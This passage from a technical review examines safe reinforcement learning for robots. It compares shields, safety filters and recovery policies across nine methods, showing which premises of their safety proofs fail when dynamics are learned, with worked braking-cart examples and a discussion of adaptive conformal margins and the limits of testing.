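Hopper is the largest system in the tests, with 11 state variables and three motors. It receives one point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The shield overrode the task policy at every step, so the linear backup policy controlled the robot for the whole episode. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but did not learn to hop, so its return was exactly 1,000.

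The cause was a very small invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli designed the backup policy from a linear approximation of the dynamics near a standing position, then searched for the largest region in which it worked. They repeatedly doubled a size parameter, and the fourth doubling failed the test. The shield accepts an action only if the last ellipsoid of the predicted recovery fits inside this region. If a variable's standard deviation is 0.01, the ellipsoid extends 0.038 to each side at z = 3.82, so if the region allows only 0.03, the shield rejects every action, even harmless ones. A stricter risk limit makes this worse because it widens the ellipsoid but not the region.

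The obstacle was the backup policy, which the engineer supplies and which works only close to standing. A hopping robot leaves that region with every jump, and linear approximations describe the contact at landing poorly. More data would not have helped, because MPS and Dynamic MPS had the true dynamics and also earned exactly 1,000. CPO was free to learn to hop but earned only 1,005, so the shielded methods earned almost as much in this test.

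The listed bound of 0.90 also means something different here, because no task action passed the check and the robot therefore never took any of the 1,000 step risks that the theorem adds up. Its safety depended entirely on the invariant set, and if that set were invariant, the probability of a violation would be zero. The researchers tested each candidate region with 256 simulated runs but did not prove that it was invariant. Even if no run fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

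Goodall and Belardinelli propose richer or learned backup policies that can stabilise the robot over a larger region. Recovery RL and SEVI show that a robot can learn such policies, but the shield's bound also requires an invariant set for whichever backup policy the shield uses. Goodall and Belardinelli regard verifying a large enough invariant set as an open problem for robots that make and break contact with the ground.

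## Which premises of a safety proof fail when dynamics are learned

The guaranteed methods described so far all use versions of the argument that the robot may act freely as long as it keeps a way back to safety. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the general form in *The Safety Filter*. Their filter has a fallback policy (the recovery policy), a monitor that scores each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback policy could keep the robot safe afterwards, under every disturbance within the assumed limits. An approved action therefore leads to a state from which the robot again has a safe action. If the fallback policy's own action passes the check at the start, the robot stays safe from then on, whatever the task policy proposes.

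This proof does not depend on how the monitor works, only on its approvals being correct. With a learned dynamics model, that requires several facts about the real robot. Written out as a chain, the premises are:

1. The robot starts in a state from which the recovery policy can keep it safe.
2. A bound on the model's error holds for every state and action that occurs.
3. The bound still holds after many steps of prediction.
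4. The recovery policy works from every state in which it takes over.
5. The set in which recovery ends is invariant for the real robot, not only for the model.
6. The robot senses its state and any violation correctly.

If each premise fails with a probability of at most 1%, the probability that all six hold is at least 94%, whether or not the failures are independent. If nobody can bound the failure probability of one premise, the proof gives no minimum probability that all six hold.

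### The nine cases compared

In the table, "proved" means the premise follows from others that the method assumes or estimates. "Assumed" means the designer must supply the premise or take it for granted. "Estimated" means a learned or measured quantity replaces it. "Absent" means the method has nothing in this role. For methods without a dynamics model, the second column refers to the safety critic's error.

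| Case | 1. Safe start | 2. Error bound | 3. Many steps | 4. Recovery works | 5. Invariant final set | 6. Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process proofs (Berkenkamp and colleagues; Koller and colleagues) | assumed | assumed | proved | proved | proved by the former, assumed by the latter | assumed |
| Reachability on a quadrotor (Fisac and colleagues) | assumed | estimated | proved | proved | proved | assumed |
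| Recovery RL | estimated | absent | estimated | estimated | absent | assumed |
| *SafeExplorer* | assumed | absent | absent | estimated | absent | assumed |
| SMBPO | absent | assumed | estimated | absent | absent | assumed |
| Agile But Safe | estimated | absent | estimated | estimated | absent | estimated |
| Latent safety filter | estimated | absent (estimated in UNISafe) | estimated | estimated | estimated | estimated |
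| *SEVI* | estimated | estimated | estimated | assumed | absent | assumed |
| Recovery shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | assumed | assumed | assumed | estimated | assumed | assumed |

No method proves the second premise. The proofs in the first two rows assume the error bound is right, and that bound comes from the designer or a statistical fit. *SafeExplorer* proves a property of the training gradient but does not prove a limit on falls.

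The entries describe each method's theory, where there is one. The experiments often don't satisfy all of its premises. For example, Berkenkamp et al. and Koller et al. set the width of their confidence intervals by hand.

### When the error bound is wrong

Suppose the model predicts that the cart can brake at 2.5 m/s², but the true rate is 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m, so the filter lets the task policy drive until the cart is 0.8 m from the wall. Full braking then leaves a squared speed of 4 − 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The error in the braking rate alone caused the collision, since the cart started safely, sensed its position correctly and braked as hard as it could.

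An interval of 2.5 ± 0.5 m/s² would have prevented the crash, because a filter that plans for the lowest rate starts braking at 1 m, but an interval of 2.5 ± 0.2 m/s² would have been too narrow. The width therefore matters as much as the best guess, and it is the part the designer has to justify.

Brunke and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated quadrotor. The prior model had 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia, so it underestimated how strongly the quadrotor would respond to full thrust. A predictive controller that used only this model quickly broke a position limit. A second controller added a Gaussian process tuned on 800 measurements. It kept a distance from the limit proportional to the Gaussian process's 95% confidence interval, and it stayed within the limit. So learning can correct a wrong model if the data cover the states the robot will visit.

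Outside those states, the bound has to rest on assumptions rather than data. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that safe learning is impossible in general without such assumptions, since a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can lead to completely different behavior. They therefore assume that the dynamics have a known maximum steepness. A foot hitting the ground violates this assumption, which is one reason Brunke and colleagues list legged robots among the open challenges. They also warn that such assumptions are hard to verify before the robot operates.

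A designer can always widen the bound on disturbances. Hsu and colleagues note that for any recorded history, there is some set of disturbances that explains it. In the extreme case, the disturbance alone determines the next state. The bound then cannot be wrong because the model fits every possible recording, but no action would pass the safety check.

### How small errors grow

Even a correct one-step bound may be too loose to use after many steps. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most *L* per step. After *n* steps, the error is at most

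ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error can reach about 0.57 after 20 steps. With L = 1.2 it can reach 1.87, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1. At L = 1, the formula becomes nε. Whether the third premise is realistic therefore depends mostly on *L*, which can be lowered by including a feedback controller in the plan, as Koller and colleagues do.

Shorter predictions also limit the error, but they leave the robot less time to reach the final set. If a cart needs ten steps to stop, a five-step plan cannot prove that it is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the problem by checking that a Lyapunov function decreases at every step, but this requires the function and a grid over the whole region.

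Controllers that run in real time often approximate the growth of prediction uncertainty instead of bounding it. Brunke and colleagues mention designs that hold the Gaussian process's uncertainty fixed over the whole prediction, and warn that such approximations can cause a controller to violate its probabilistic constraints. Another design trains a neural network to predict how far trajectories will spread. The network can underestimate the spread because its training data rarely cover every case.

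Errors also accumulate in a safety critic, even though it doesn't chain predictions together, because its estimate for one state depends on its estimate for the next. If the two sides of the critic's Bellman equation differ by at most ε everywhere, the error in its estimate can be as large as ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, the entire range from no risk to certain failure. With γ = 0.85 it is 0.07, but the estimate then mostly reflects the risk of failure within the next few steps.

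### Why the policy finds the model's mistakes

A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the actions a policy chooses, because maximizing reward can favour actions whose safety the model overestimates. Suppose the cart can drive towards the wall in any of ten lanes, and its true braking rate is 2 m/s² in all of them. The model's estimates of this rate have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². Braking later earns more reward, so the policy picks the lane with the highest estimate, which is about 2.15 m/s² on average. With that estimate, the cart brakes 0.93 m from the wall and hits it at about 0.5 m/s.

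Each estimate was unbiased, but choosing the best of ten introduced a bias that grows with the number of options. With 100 lanes, the highest estimate would be about 2.25 m/s². Training a policy repeats this selection many thousands of times over states and actions. The policy therefore drifts towards states and actions where the model's errors are in its favour, unless the model is accurate enough that there are none.

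This is why the second premise requires a bound that holds for all states and actions together. A test on random actions measures the average error, which can be small while the error at the chosen action is large. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot corrects the mistake by trying the action, observing the bad outcome and refitting the model, but in the lane example that outcome is a crash. A filter that plans with the lowest plausible braking rate makes lanes with little data look worse instead of better.

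### When the policy changes after the critic has learned

A critic's risk estimate for an action depends on the policy assumed to act afterwards. Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 s. If it coasts for one step, it will be at 1.1 m and can still stop. A critic trained on a policy that always brakes next will correctly give this action a risk of zero. Later in training, the task policy may learn to coast twice. The cart will then be at 0.9 m after the second step and unable to stop, so the first coast, which had zero risk under the old policy, now leads to a certain collision.

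A correct override at the second step would still save the cart. But the critic must then estimate the risk of coasting at 1.1 m without any data, because the earlier policy never coasted there. A critic can also overestimate risk, as Recovery RL's did on the physical quadruped of Yang and colleagues.

Recovery RL's critic evaluates the combined behaviour of two policies that both keep learning, so its target changes throughout training. The general proof avoids this because its monitor evaluates only what the fallback policy can achieve after the action. If the fallback policy is fixed, the correct evaluation does not change when the task policy does.

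This does not affect methods like Agile But Safe, which train only in simulation and then freeze both policies. But methods that limit expected cost during training have a related weakness. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that they typically ensure safety only for the final policy, not while the robot is learning.

### Starting, stopping and sensing

The first premise is circular for a robot without prior knowledge, because the robot needs a model to certify its first action and data from its actions to build that model. Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery shield and SMBPO both start by collecting random experience, with nothing to check it. The other methods avoid this problem by starting with an engineer's controller, a simulator or recorded failures.

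Premise 4 can fail even with a good recovery policy if the switch to it comes too late. In Recovery RL's block-lifting task, nearly all violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over. *SEVI* does not check whether the recovery action is safe. Computing time also delays the switch. If a decision takes 1.7 s, a cart at 2 m/s travels 3.4 m before the override can start.

The final set depends on conditions that the model may leave out. A stationary cart with its brakes on is safe on a level floor, but if the friction coefficient is 0.2, it slides on a ramp steeper than about 11 degrees. A hovering quadrotor is safe only until its battery runs out.

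The invariant set in Goodall and Belardinelli must remain invariant under all disturbances and measurement errors. The disturbances have a known bound, but the paper models the measurement errors with a normal distribution, which is unbounded. Under a linear policy, a very large measurement error causes a very large error in the control action, so in general the set can be invariant only if the measurement errors are bounded too.

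Most proofs also assume correct sensing. Brunke and colleagues call this an open challenge, because cameras do not measure the state directly. Hsu and colleagues show how a proof can include limited vision. A robot in an unmapped building records the space it has seen to be free, and its filter rejects any action after which it could not stop within that space. The robot therefore never hits a wall it has not yet seen, provided that its vision system never marks an occupied place as free. Agile But Safe's vision network made this error in a dim corridor, where it missed an object and the robot collided.

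Hsu and colleagues add that a proof in discrete time must also cover the moments between steps. A drone that flies at 5 m/s and checks its position every 0.1 s moves half a metre between checks, so it could hit a thin cable that lies between two checked positions.

### What tests can show

If the premises are uncertain, one can instead test the whole system and count failures. For a robot that fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence. For large *n*, it is close to

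3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours of robot time at one minute per trial. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

The trials must also resemble later use, and the policy must not change. Strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts after every training update, so testing can support a claim about a finished policy but hardly one about a robot that is still learning. Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but they test the robot under the simulator's physics, so even a million perfect runs would not reveal that the simulator has the wrong friction.

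A robot can also have a low average failure rate and still fail every time in a rare condition. Suppose the cart meets ice in one trial out of 50,000 and always crashes on it. There is a 55% chance that no ice appears in 30,000 trials, and the claim of at most one failure in 10,000 would still be true. Hsu and colleagues describe this problem for automated driving, where a system can fail systematically in rare conditions and still count as statistically safe.

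Testing one premise at a time sometimes takes less testing overall. If overrides occur in 1% of episodes and at most 1% of recoveries fail, failed recoveries occur in at most one episode in 10,000. Bounding the recovery failure rate at 1% takes about 300 recoveries without a failure, if testers can set up states like those in which real overrides happen. This calculation leaves out failures the critic does not flag, which have to be counted separately.

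### Does conformal prediction restore the guarantee?

Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues use to set UNISafe's threshold, takes past prediction errors and computes a margin that the next error will exceed with at most a chosen probability. It needs no assumption about the model, so it could get around the second premise, but only if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot that keeps changing its model and policy violates this condition.

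*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an adaptive version. Its safe set is the set of states where a barrier function *h* is at least zero. In one step, *h* may fall by at most 70%, so if *h* is 1 now, it must be at least 0.3 at the next step. The learned model predicts the next value, and the filter raises the required minimum by a margin for the model's error. With a margin of 0.1, the prediction must be at least 0.4. Among the actions that satisfy this, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal.

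The margin is a quantile of the errors observed so far. After each step, the method adjusts the quantile's error rate α by

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ(α* − eₖ),

where α* is the target rate and δ the step size. The term eₖ is 1 if the actual error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α, which widens the margin, and every other step raises α and narrows it. The paper's text gives the opposite direction, but this one follows from its formula for the quantile.

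Adding up the adjustments over *K* steps shows what the rule achieves:

average miss rate = α* + (α₁ − αₖ₊₁)/(δK), with k = K.

If the margin becomes infinite whenever α falls to zero or below, α cannot drop much below zero. The last term then becomes small over a long run, and the average miss rate ends up at or near the target, even if conditions change. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, but it applies only to the average over the run, not to any single step.

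A long run of accurate predictions can leave the margin too small when conditions change. With a target miss rate of 2% and a step size of 0.05, α rises by 0.001 after each step without a miss. If the cart drives for 480 steps without a miss on a floor where the model predicts unusually well, α rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and the margin shrinks to the median of the past errors. If the cart then reaches a wet patch, each miss lowers α by 0.049, so there can be 11 misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The miss rate over all 491 steps is 2.2%, close to the target, but at ten decisions per second the 11 misses last 1.1 s, longer than the cart needs to stop from 2 m/s on a dry floor.

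An infinite margin does not help the cart either, because no action can then satisfy the filter's condition. The method has no backup policy for this case, and its theorem does not show that some action within the motor's limits will always satisfy the condition. Keeping the average on target therefore does not establish the fourth premise.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless state a probability of at least 1 − α for each step. They take it from the formula for ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data, although they explain that online learning does not provide such data. Their theorem is therefore stronger than the adaptive rule justifies. Cao and Bansal use a similar rule in their latent filter, but they state their bound as a share of steps, which the rule supports.

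The simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. The paper tested a cart with a pole, whose model had the wrong masses and pole length, and a quadrotor with the wrong mass and an unmodelled wind. Each method ran 100 times, and a run counted as safe only if *h* stayed positive in all training episodes:

| System | Barrier without margin | Barrier with adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 19% of runs safe | 100% of runs safe |
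| Quadrotor | 0% of runs safe | 98% of runs safe |

These results are strong evidence that the margin helps, but they do not confirm the 2% target, because the target applies to steps and the table counts whole runs. If 2% of steps independently led to a violation, a 50-step run would be safe 36% of the time. Most misses evidently did no harm, possibly because the robot was far from the boundary or the model had overestimated the danger. At 95% confidence, the results are compatible with failure rates of up to 3% and 6% per run. The method has not yet run on a physical robot.

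### Partial assurance or proved backups

If neither proofs nor tests can fully certify a learned system, one option is to accept partial assurance where failures do little damage. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate when uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that may occasionally bump into something. Brunke and colleagues place safety critics, including Recovery RL's, at the lowest of their three levels, where a method only encourages safety. But they also say reinforcement learning extends to larger classes of systems because it needs fewer assumptions about the model. If each failure breaks a connector, a filter that halves the number of failures also halves the repair cost, even without a proof of safety.

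The stricter view is that a filter should be trusted only if someone has verified its backup. Hsu and colleagues write that filters based on neural-network critics "come with no guarantees", although they have proved useful in practice. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that verifying a simple backup controller is much easier than verifying a learned task policy. A later review, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), treats three such methods in one framework: backup barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. It compares the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive, and so how much freedom each leaves the task policy. The main drawback of the strict view is that it reduces this freedom. Safety is easy to prove for a robot that never moves, and the shielded Hopper stood still for entire episodes.

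Hsu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which reinforcement learning trains the fallback policy and the filter checks that policy before each action, as in Bastani's shield. The filter computes all the states the robot could reach under the assumed disturbances, rather than simulating a single trajectory.

This largely removes the need to choose between a learned and a proved backup, but it doesn't change the model's error bound. If the braking rate is 2.5 m/s² in the model but 2 m/s² on the actual floor, the check approves the same fatal action whether the backup is a neural network or a textbook controller. A proof for a hand-designed backup also depends on the dynamics the engineer assumed. There is therefore a stronger case for being strict about the model and the final set than about whether the backup policy was learned.

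For that part of the chain, Hsu and colleagues recommend stating the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system has to work safely. In their view, a guarantee only rules out specified failures under specified conditions. For the cart, the conditions might be a level, dry floor, a maximum load and a braking rate of at least 2 m/s². An operator can measure the braking rate every morning in an open space and lower the speed limit if the rate has dropped.
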